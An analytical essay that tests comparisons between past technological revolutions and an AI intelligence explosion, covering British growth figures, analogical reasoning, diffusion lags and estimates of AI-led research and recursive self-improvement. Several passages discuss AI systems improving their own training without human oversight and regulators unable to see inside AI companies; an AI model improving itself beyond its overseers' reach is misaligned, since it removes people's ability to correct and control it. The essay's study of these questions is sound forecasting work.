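# Where the comparison between past technological revolutions and an intelligence explosion breaks down

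## The comparison with past technological revolutions and how to test it

People often try to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect societies by comparing it to the steam engine, electricity and the computer. They usually describe a pattern in which a new technology disrupts the way people work, existing laws and organisations no longer fit the economy, years of hardship and conflict follow, and new rules eventually resolve the problems. A good deal of history supports this pattern. Whether it would hold for AI depends partly on speed, and some researchers think AI could develop faster than any earlier technology because AI systems would do the research.

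Doubts about the comparison centre on four differences. Change that once took decades might take years. It might reach many countries at nearly the same time, whereas steam and electricity reached some countries long before others. Unlike engines, AI systems can draft laws and take part in political argument. And AI may automate the labour that gave ordinary people their bargaining power, the ability to put pressure on those in power by withholding work, taxes or military service.

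### The terms

A technological revolution is a cluster of inventions that changes how most of an economy produces and organises work. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) cite a count of five since 1770, in order: steam power and coal, factories and railways, electricity and the internal combustion engine, mass production, and, since about 1980, computers and the Internet. They rank the Industrial Revolution as a whole above any one of the five. In their view, only the Industrial Revolution and the much earlier spread of farming fundamentally changed human life.

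Most of these clusters formed around a general-purpose technology, which is usable in most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The standard example is electricity, which brought lighting and telephones, and then many products that nobody had in mind at the start. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that the large productivity gains tend to come late, after people have made many complementary inventions.

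Two more terms come from the study of politics and economic history. A critical juncture is a short period in which choices have an unusually large and lasting effect on institutions (the laws, organisations and settled practices through which a society runs its affairs), such as when a country writes a constitution after losing a war. Path dependence is the tendency of an early choice to become harder to reverse as people and organisations adapt to it. For example, typists still use the QWERTY keyboard layout, from an 1878 patent, because they have already learned it. Path dependence is why choices made during a critical juncture have such lasting effects.

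An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would then do the same. The term refers to what AI systems can do, not how soon people use them. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into use, may take far longer than the invention did, and much of the disagreement about AI is about diffusion.

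### The comparison as an argument

Writers seldom set the comparison out step by step. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Past technological revolutions unsettled the institutions of their time.
2. Each opened a period in which people could choose among several ways of rebuilding those institutions.
3. A workable settlement followed, usually decades later.
4. AI is a technology of the same kind.
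5. So AI will unsettle institutions, open a period of choice and end in a workable settlement.

Makrehchi (2025) makes nearly this argument in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. He writes that institutions are often slow but eventually adapt, as markets develop new products, standards bodies write standards, and regulators catch up. He reviews seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the Internet, and finds none that stayed ungovernable.

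The argument depends most on its third step, and Makrehchi's own list gives some reason to be careful with it. The seven include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492. He describes it as a demographic shock that evolving states and markets absorbed, but the Aztec and Inca states did not absorb it. Whether an upheaval ended in a workable settlement depends on whose institutions one follows, and the people who later describe it mostly live under the institutions that survived.

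Makrehchi also sets out a rival view, in which AI systems improve themselves in feedback loops and oversight fails to keep up, and proposes five tests to tell which view fits. The tests are whether simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform; whether the systems materially improve their own training without human oversight; whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm; whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress; and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. These are sensible things to watch, but several of them, especially the last, give a clear answer only once events are well under way. To judge the comparison beforehand, one has to know why earlier settlements came about.

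### Britain from 1760 to 1870

The usual comparison is with Britain's Industrial Revolution, which Kim Byung-yeon, an economist at Seoul National University, divides into three stages in a newspaper column from the autumn of 2026. Between 1760 and 1780, inventors produced general-purpose technologies such as James Watt's steam engine, and economic growth averaged 0.9 percent a year. Between 1780 and 1830, those technologies spread through manufacturing, and growth averaged 1.6 percent. Between 1830 and 1870, Britain reformed its electoral system, expanded schooling and improved working conditions, and growth averaged 2.4 percent. Kim thinks that these reforms were decisive, and that without them conflict over inequality might have destroyed the earlier gains.

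Economic historians' figures support the growth rates. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, puts the growth of total output at 0.85 percent a year for 1760–1780, 1.48 percent for 1780–1800, 1.62 percent for 1800–1830 and 2.36 percent for 1830–1856. The stage dates match the periods economic historians conventionally average over, with two periods combined to make the middle stage. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, note that these conventional dates do not quite fit the peaks of the business cycle, which on one standard method fell in 1761, 1783, 1802, 1831 and 1866. The years 1780 and 1830 are convenient dividing points, but nothing in the output figures makes either a turning point.

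A more serious qualification is that Kim's rates describe the whole economy, and Britain's population was growing fast. Broadberry and van Leeuwen separate the two, in percent a year:

| Period | Total output | Population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

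For the first seventy years, output per head grew very little by modern standards, and its growth slowed in the early nineteenth century. Output per hour followed much the same pattern. Crafts estimates that it was flat from 1760 to 1780, then grew by less than half a percent a year until 1830, 1.11 percent until 1856 and 2.06 percent until 1873. He warns that the estimates of hours worked are uncertain, and other estimates would imply that output per hour fell in the late eighteenth century. He also estimates that before 1830 steam added only 0.014 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

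In the early 1980s, the standard estimate was that total factor productivity grew 1.3 percent a year in 1801–1830; Crafts now estimates 0.19 percent. Older accounts showed faster growth partly because they relied on an index of industrial output that in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the two fastest-growing industries. Crafts sees no "take-off", the economist Walt Rostow's term for a sudden leap into sustained growth.

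On these estimates, the Industrial Revolution was slow, which makes it a poor model of a sudden shock. Machines caused real upheaval in the trades they entered, but for two generations they affected a fairly small part of the economy, and British institutions never had to cope with a rapid, general transformation. Faster growth and reform then came in the same decades. Kim takes this as a sign that reform completed the revolution. The timing fits equally well with Crafts's argument that steam had finally become good enough to matter, or with the possibility that a richer country could better afford schools and shorter hours. Growth rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these three explanations.

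### Who uses the comparison, and for what

In 2025 and 2026, writers have used the same history for quite different purposes, one of which is reassurance. Rikki Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank in Washington), presents history as a helpful guide for times that feel unprecedented and argues that technology makes lives better. An article in The Washington Times (2026) takes a harder line, granting that AI will widen disparities in wealth and opportunity but answering that progress has always done so.

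Kim wants reform and cites Russia and South Korea as warnings. After the Soviet collapse, Russia's leaders privatised and liberalised quickly and expected institutions to develop on their own. National income fell 36 percent during Boris Yeltsin's presidency. After its 1997 financial crisis, South Korea concentrated on repaying foreign debt and, in Kim's view, neglected the institutions that protect people. He fears that Korea is now doing something similar with AI by spending heavily on hardware.

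Others use the comparison to forecast the pace of change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology" and expect no threshold of capability at which its effects suddenly appear.

These writers reach different conclusions and rely on different aspects of past revolutions. Schlott's argument requires AI to turn out as well as they did. Kim's requires only that good outcomes take deliberate work, which offers limited reassurance because, on his account, Britain's could have been bad. Narayanan and Kapoor's requires change to happen at a similar pace. A difference between AI and steam might therefore undermine one of these arguments but not the others, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the analogy" holds.

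Some uses of the comparison also need stronger support from history than others. Philosophers distinguish an argument that makes a conclusion probable from one that merely shows it deserves to be taken seriously. Kim's argument needs only the second kind of support, because preparing institutions is worthwhile if there is a fair chance that AI will strain them as industrialisation did. A forecast that change will be gradual needs history to make that outcome probable.

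### A test for historical lessons

Counting the ways AI resembles steam power and the ways it differs is a poor test of the comparison, because many similarities and differences have no bearing on the conclusion. Philosophers who study analogy have mostly given up on this kind of counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. "Has the same colour as" among swans behaves logically just like "is the same length as" among line segments, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

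British negligence cases show that one condition can matter more than overall likeness in a comparison. In 1932 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held a drinks manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. Judges later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They refused to apply it for a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger beer, but the outcome depended on whether the victim could have inspected the product or equipment.

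Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, gave this way of thinking a general form in the 1960s. She borrowed vocabulary from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the features of the first case that may or may not have a counterpart in the second the neutral analogy. Between steam and AI, usefulness across many sectors belongs to the positive analogy, and AI's ability to write a legal brief belongs to the negative. The feature people argue about, whether a settlement will follow, is neutral. Hesse separated likenesses between the two cases from causal connections inside each. To carry a feature over to the second case, she required that it be causally connected to the shared features in the first, and that no essential part of that connection be among the known differences.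 Her example is the old analogy between heat and a flowing fluid, which she thought became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

In 2010, Paul Bartha kept the emphasis on connections inside the first case and argued that which features are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. He asks an advocate of an analogy to state exactly how the shared features lead to the result in the first case, and then asks whether the second case lacks anything this explanation relies on. He calls any such gap a critical disanalogy.

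Applied to history, this becomes a procedure of four steps:

1. State the lesson that somebody draws from the past.
2. Name the mechanism that made it true there.
3. Name the condition that the mechanism needed in order to work.
4. Ask whether that condition holds for AI.

A relevant difference is one that removes a condition on which the lesson depended. All other differences, however striking, leave the lesson alone.

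Some differences don't weaken the comparison. For example, steam engines burned coal, while AI runs on computer chips. Suppose the lesson is that a general-purpose technology raises productivity across an economy only after a long delay. The delay occurs because firms have to reorganise their work and other people have to invent complements to the technology. The lesson applies when the technology has many possible uses for which existing firms are not yet organised. The difference between coal and chips doesn't matter here because neither the cause of the delay nor the condition for it depends on fuel.

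The same difference can undermine another lesson. Suppose somebody argues that the first places to industrialise will be those with the key raw material, because many early industrial towns grew up near coalfields. Those towns grew there because coal was expensive to move. Chips are light and travel by air, so that reason doesn't apply to them. This is an example of Bartha's point about essential differences, and it is why the procedure has to start with the lesson.

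The familiar lesson about jobs from industrialisation would no longer hold if an AI system could do nearly all work. Makrehchi repeats the lesson that industrialisation eliminated some occupations and created others, such as mechanics, managers and machine operators, and that AI will likewise reorganise jobs around human strengths such as judgement and relationships. Industrialisation created jobs because machines took over particular tasks and made goods cheaper, so people bought more of them, and the extra production needed workers for everything the machines could not do, such as minding and repairing the looms and running the mill. This depended on a large remainder of tasks that people did better or more cheaply than any machine. An AI system able to do nearly all work would also do the new tasks, including minding and repairing other machines, leaving almost none for people.

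If a condition of the comparison fails, the past no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. People might still find work in a world of very capable machines, perhaps because customers prefer a human nurse or because the machines are scarce and in use elsewhere. Anyone who expects this would need to argue for it directly, without relying on the history of mechanics and mill managers.

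The procedure's second step is a weak spot because historians often disagree about mechanisms. For example, the condition to look for depends on whether Britain's reforms caused growth, followed from it or merely coincided with it. Some good analogies have also worked with no known mechanism. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin correctly guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning. He based the guess on a dozen observed properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, though he could not say why those properties should go with an attraction to points. But he could check those properties and propose an experiment, whereas historical lessons about technology rest on a handful of cases that no one can rerun. Where the mechanism is in dispute, the test can show only that the lesson carries over if one account of the past is correct and fails if another is.

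### Consoling endings

The choice of precedents can skew even a careful test. In *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter essay of 3 October 2026, the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that this choice is rarely neutral. The precedents people currently reach for include fascism, the nuclear arms race and the Cold War, and he points out that fascism lost and the great powers managed the arms race. In his summary, "You start with uncertainty, reach for history and arrive at a narrative" with a reassuring conclusion, which is more consoling because nobody states it. He suspects that people would not invoke their favourite precedents so lightly if those had ended in nightmares. He grants that such discussions are often fruitful and that a hopeful story can rally allies, but he worries that they make people underestimate how new the situation is.

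Tooze does not discuss the Industrial Revolution, but his point easily applies to it. Writers who want to calm readers choose it largely because it ended in mass prosperity. Suspicion about that motive is a reason to check a comparison more carefully, and to test grim precedents such as colonial conquest the same way. It does not show that any particular comparison fails, since a consoling comparison can still be accurate.

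Tooze's stronger argument is about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It works much as the four steps do, and it holds whether or not anyone finds the precedent comforting. He says the AI race differs from that project in its political economy, because private fortunes and borrowed money now drive the technology. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have set off a stock market crash. If the lesson is that a government can halt or redirect a dangerous technology when it decides to, the condition was that halting it would do little harm to the wider economy. That condition looks doubtful for AI.

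Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber technology policy at Oxford, has made a related objection. In a talk to journalists, reported in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, she said that AI differs from the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the Internet in speed, scale, persistence, economic impact and accountability. The article warns that such analogies create "a false sense of security", but that phrase is the reporter's. Her list is a start, but it doesn't show which lesson from the past each difference would undermine. Her remarks on government are more useful for this. Rosen says that officials cannot see enough of the most advanced systems, particularly those that companies have not released, and that governments are short of technical staff. Past settlements relied on inspectors and lawmakers being able to find out what was going on in factories,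 and that condition is missing if they cannot do the same in AI companies.

Defenders of precedent can reply that people who give up on history still make assumptions but no longer examine them. Kim repeats a London finance executive's advice that in a period like this one must look back centuries, and adds that theories and data from recent decades may not be enough. Without the older cases, people would be left with those decades as their unstated model of how change works. Tooze, after rejecting the Manhattan Project as a precedent, turns to films and describes the AI race as a mixture of *Dr Strangelove*, Gordon Gekko and *The Big Short*.

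This reply is partly right, because in some fields analogy may be the only evidence available. Archaeologists worked out the probable meaning of marks on the necks of ancient Peruvian pots from the marks that living potters in the region use to tell their own pots apart in a shared kiln. But the reply shows only that precedents are worth consulting, and leaves open whether their conclusions apply to AI. Economic models and direct measurements of what AI systems can do also provide evidence. A bad analogy can be worse than none when it decides what people look for. Some nineteenth-century physicists believed that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and for many years they searched the light for the patterns of a vibrating fork. The correct explanation came from quantum theory, which did not draw on that analogy. An official who is sure that AI will follow the timetable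 of steam may similarly watch only the indicators that change slowly.

### Three scenarios

Whether a condition holds for AI often depends on how AI develops, which nobody knows, so most lessons need more than one verdict. Three scenarios cover the main possibilities. In slow diffusion, AI spreads through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In the compressed decade, the same amount of change happens within about ten years, but production still needs human labour. In general automation, AI can do nearly all work.

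An intelligence explosion would not by itself determine which of these scenarios occurs. AI systems might become extraordinarily capable within a year or two, but if hospitals, courts and building firms took twenty years to adopt them, the result would still be slow diffusion, at least for a while. The lesson about new occupations applies only if people still have tasks that machines cannot do. That condition holds under slow diffusion, much as it did for steam. It also holds in the compressed decade, but workers would have to find and learn the new jobs within a few years, whereas the children of British weavers had time to grow up into other trades. Under general automation, the condition would no longer hold.

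## How fast AI could change technology and the economy

Which of the three scenarios comes about depends on how much AI speeds up invention and how quickly people use the inventions. The most detailed case for very fast change is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To convey the pace, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. In that decade, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and the first moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later.

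The decade they have in mind begins soon after AI matches human researchers, whenever that happens, and they assume that nobody agrees to slow AI development down. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems come to substitute for human researchers.
2. After that, AI research effort keeps growing far faster than human effort, at about 25-fold a year against about 4 percent.
3. The extra effort produces new technology, despite diminishing returns and slow experiments.
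4. People, firms and governments put the technology to use.

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the first three premises at length. Apart from a discussion of automated factories, they say much less about the fourth, which is the premise that people who compare AI with electricity are most likely to reject.

### The growth figures

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades and could do so much sooner. When they wrote in early 2025, the best models outscored experts with doctorates on a set of hard science questions. Eighteen months earlier, GPT-4 had done little better than guessing. The length of machine-learning task that models could usually finish was doubling about every seven months, and on that trend models would handle many tasks that take a month within three to six years. They warn that test questions are clearly defined and give quick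 feedback, while researchers have to choose a direction and often wait days for a result.

For the second premise, they measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to make the same contribution. The figure of 25 is the product of two trends. Each year, AI companies use about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about ten. GPT-3.5, for example, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better score on a standard test cost about four cents. A company that kept its models at the same ability could therefore run about 25 times as many copies each year.

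The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that human research effort grew 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015. A 25-fold yearly rise in AI effort is an increase of 2,400 percent, so MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it is growing about 600 times faster than human effort.

Growth rates do not show how much research AI does now, but at these rates the starting point matters less than one might expect. If AI contributed 1 percent as much as human researchers, its contribution would match theirs in about 17 months at 25-fold annual growth. If it contributed 0.01 percent as much, matching them would take just under three years. The calculation assumes that the models can do research at all. Running 25 times as many copies of a model that cannot design a useful experiment adds nothing, so the second premise depends heavily on the first.

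The trends will also run into limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the computing power for the largest training runs to grow perhaps another 10,000-fold before electricity and other constraints bind. They therefore give two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers:

| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
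| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort, total over ten years | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

Only the aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms, which make the systems more capable, and progress continues without extra hardware. Feedback of this kind is common but usually weak. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, made research slightly faster in 1959, including research on the next copier, but the effect faded almost immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that AI's loop would drive accelerating progress at roughly even, though their main conclusion doesn't depend on this happening.

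### From research effort to technology

More researchers do not produce proportionally more technology, for two reasons. People find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. And researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both with a formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

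Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. Following Bloom and his colleagues, they set λ at 0.75, which means that a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up research only about 30-fold. They set β at 2.4, so progress slows as technology advances unless effort keeps rising. If effort grows 4 percent a year, technology grows 1.25 percent a year. A century at that rate makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive, which is what they mean by "a century of progress".

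For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow 40 percent a year, or another 29-fold over ten years, because ideas get harder to find. Together these make an increase of a little over 600-fold, or roughly one doubling a year. In the conservative scenario, research effort grows 10 million-fold, which by this formula is enough for more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

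Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to work in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the effect by giving thinking a weight of 70 percent and physical inputs a weight of 30 percent, based on the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If physical inputs do not grow, the first jump in thinking has to be about 3.7 times larger to compensate, and its later growth about 43 percent faster. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase in AI effort, which is still a thousandth of what the conservative scenario provides.

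This version of the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, though at a worsening rate. In a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable possibility, in which AI researchers finish all the work that can be done in parallel and then can do little but wait for experiments that must be run one after another. On that model, a 10 million-fold increase in effort raises the growth of technology to 19.6 percent a year, only a little above the 15 percent they count as a tenfold speed-up. The model also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that once this is included the case "no longer seems clear". Even the 100 trillion-fold increase in the aggressive scenario would only about double the growth rate. If this model is right, the exact growth rate of AI effort matters much less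 than how much research has to wait for physical experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research least in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as high-energy particle physics and drug development, which relies on human trials that are hard to hurry. They expect the largest speed-ups in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation. They argue that average progress could be extremely fast even if medicine and particle physics made none. They also expect AI to help the slow fields by reusing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations and designing the rest far more carefully.

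The averaging argument has a weakness, which the paper mentions in a footnote. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and its share of total output can shrink. American farms now account for less than 1 percent of the country's output because they became so productive. Software's share could shrink too, leaving overall growth to depend mostly on health care, construction and other sectors where progress is slow.

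The formula also relies on the fourth premise without stating it. The growth figures behind the formula measure productivity, which rises only when people use a technology, so they reflect the usual delays between invention and use. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a lag of a few years could postpone the decade of rapid progress but wouldn't prevent it. Their view assumes that the lag would stay about the same length even if inventions arrived ten times as fast.

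### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as normal technology, think the main thing to explain is the lag between a technical advance and its effects on society. They distinguish four stages, in which researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of language models (the capability), AI code editors (the product) and individuals making simple apps for themselves (early adoption). The final stage might be software tailored to each person.

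Different things limit the speed of each stage, and better AI mostly affects the first. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give an example of the limits on the second and third. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day, although hundreds of millions of people had access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust figures that show how quickly an AI product gained users. Similarly, according to Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

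The last stage can take longest because it may require many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They add that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that AI is good at, so something else, such as regulation, often slows an organisation down.

Their historical model is the electrification of factories. In 1990, when many economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity, the economic historian Paul David published the best-known explanation of why electrification took so long. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

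The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shafts, spread them out in single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others. The change required new buildings, new machines and people who understood the layout, and owners had little reason to scrap equipment that still worked. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

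The lesson that productivity gains come late therefore depends on the gains requiring a reorganisation, and on that reorganisation going only as fast as people learn and equipment wears out. Both conditions seem to hold for many current uses of AI. A hospital that buys a program to transcribe doctors' notes saves some typing, much as a factory owner with a new motor saved some coal.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to self-improvement. They think many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Improving an algorithm does not secure a licence, complete a clinical trial or change a hospital's routines. They also think the AI field is nowhere near self-improvement, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

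### Replies to the slow view

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but thinks they are too quick to conclude from gradual impacts that AI is like past technologies. A technology could spread slowly at first and still end up changing life more than any before it. This is a fair objection to the label "normal", though it does little to show that change will be fast.

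A stronger reply is that AI might remove one of the things that slowed electrification. Factory owners had to wait for engineers to work out how to use electric motors, but AI systems that could replace researchers could also plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI systems that design robots and manage the human workers who build them, until the robots can build more robots themselves. The delay from inventing complements would then shrink a great deal, the delay from replacing buildings would shrink less, and the delay from changing laws might hardly shrink at all.

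New firms might also avoid much of the delay. Many factory owners kept their shafts because they had already paid for them, but people building new factories had no such reason to use them. A company that starts with AI doing most of its work would not need to retrain a large workforce or replace old procedures, and it could take customers from companies that do. This works best in software and worst in fields such as medicine, where a new entrant needs the same licences as everyone else.

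Some technologies also have large effects without spreading widely. A single government with a new weapon can change world politics. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the burst of invention alone would raise most of the challenges that worry them. For those challenges, the fourth premise requires only that someone powerful uses the technology, although the economic effects still depend on widespread use.

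Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. They also point out that neither disappointing nor impressive models should change anyone's mind about the thesis, because they predict how AI will be used, not how capable it will be. Recent advances in AI research therefore bear mainly on the first two premises and do little to settle the dispute over the fourth.

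### The evidence in autumn 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most direct figures on the first premise. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without people. "Leads" is level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work has reached level 5.

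Anthropic compiled the index from its own internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The index measures how the work is divided, not how fast it goes. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The rise over six months is still remarkable, and it is what one would expect if the first premise were becoming true.

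Other evidence is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how much AI helps. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That increase is much larger than even the staff's estimate of their productivity gain, which suggests that much of the extra code adds little. On tests of AI research, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they fail most complex debugging tasks.

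Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI research has become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Suppose that algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, which makes models more capable and better able to help find the next improvement. If this raises the rate of improvement by more than 1 percent, progress accelerates by itself. If it raises the rate by less, progress slows unless people add more resources.

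They estimate the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so they assume that a percentage increase in effort eventually produces an equal percentage increase in efficiency. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent (one divided by 6.5). They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent by taking the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

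The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the true average should be even lower. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If it had climbed steadily from zero, an average of 9 percent would put the latest figure at about 18 percent, already past the threshold. They call the calculation very rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

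In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and it can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be self-sustaining across an industry but not within any one company, because companies benefit from one another's improvements, so one company's figures might not show it.

A result below the threshold counts against only the aggressive scenario in the century-in-a-decade argument, because the conservative one assumes no feedback loop. The second premise depends more on the supply of chips, and recent numbers on that supply support MacAskill and Moorhouse. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed 2.5 times for running models. Local opposition could slow this growth.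 Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad capabilities poses a difficulty for the third premise. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without becoming much better at work that is harder to check. AI research could then accelerate while the rest of science and the economy did not. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect it to bring breakthroughs in mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

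Even a narrow intelligence explosion might stall. Suppose that training a model involves two steps of equal cost and AI can speed up only one. Once the faster step costs almost nothing, training still costs about half as much as before, and further gains must come from the step that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. It looks like the start of an intelligence explosion and then stops, so a year or two of rapid progress would be weak evidence that a decade of it will follow.

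On the fourth premise, the evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires growth of more than 12 percent a year, but only once AI has matched human researchers, which has not happened. So although the survey is a good guide to how quickly firms adopt existing AI, it is a poor guide to what they would do with systems that could reorganise the firm for them. A survey of American factory owners in 1900 would probably also have found little effect from electric motors, and it would not have shown whether the surge in productivity was five or twenty years away.

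## Whether laws and institutions can change as fast

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would speed up technology more than human thought, learning and political procedure, which they call asymmetric acceleration. Machines can speed up research, but people need about as long as ever to read a report, win an argument or lose confidence in a leader. If invention, parliamentary debate, children's growth and changes in voters' opinions all sped up tenfold, history would take the same course in fewer years, and lessons from the steam age would still apply on a shorter timescale.

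Nobody knows whether invention will become ten times faster, but the figure makes the consequences easy to calculate.

### A century in ten years, or a day of one hour and forty minutes

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade, including its politics. They date each event by dividing the number of years since 1925 by ten. The Second World War then lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, falls in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

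Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The course of the crisis supports him, since most of the president's advisers favoured air strikes on the first day and took several more days to settle on a naval blockade.

The compressed crisis is an illustration rather than a forecast. Faster research would not have shortened every part of the real crisis tenfold, because much of its timing depended on how fast ships sailed and how long messages took between Moscow and Washington. Other parts would have been shorter, since the Americans wanted to act before Soviet crews finished the missile sites, and crews with better machines would have finished sooner.

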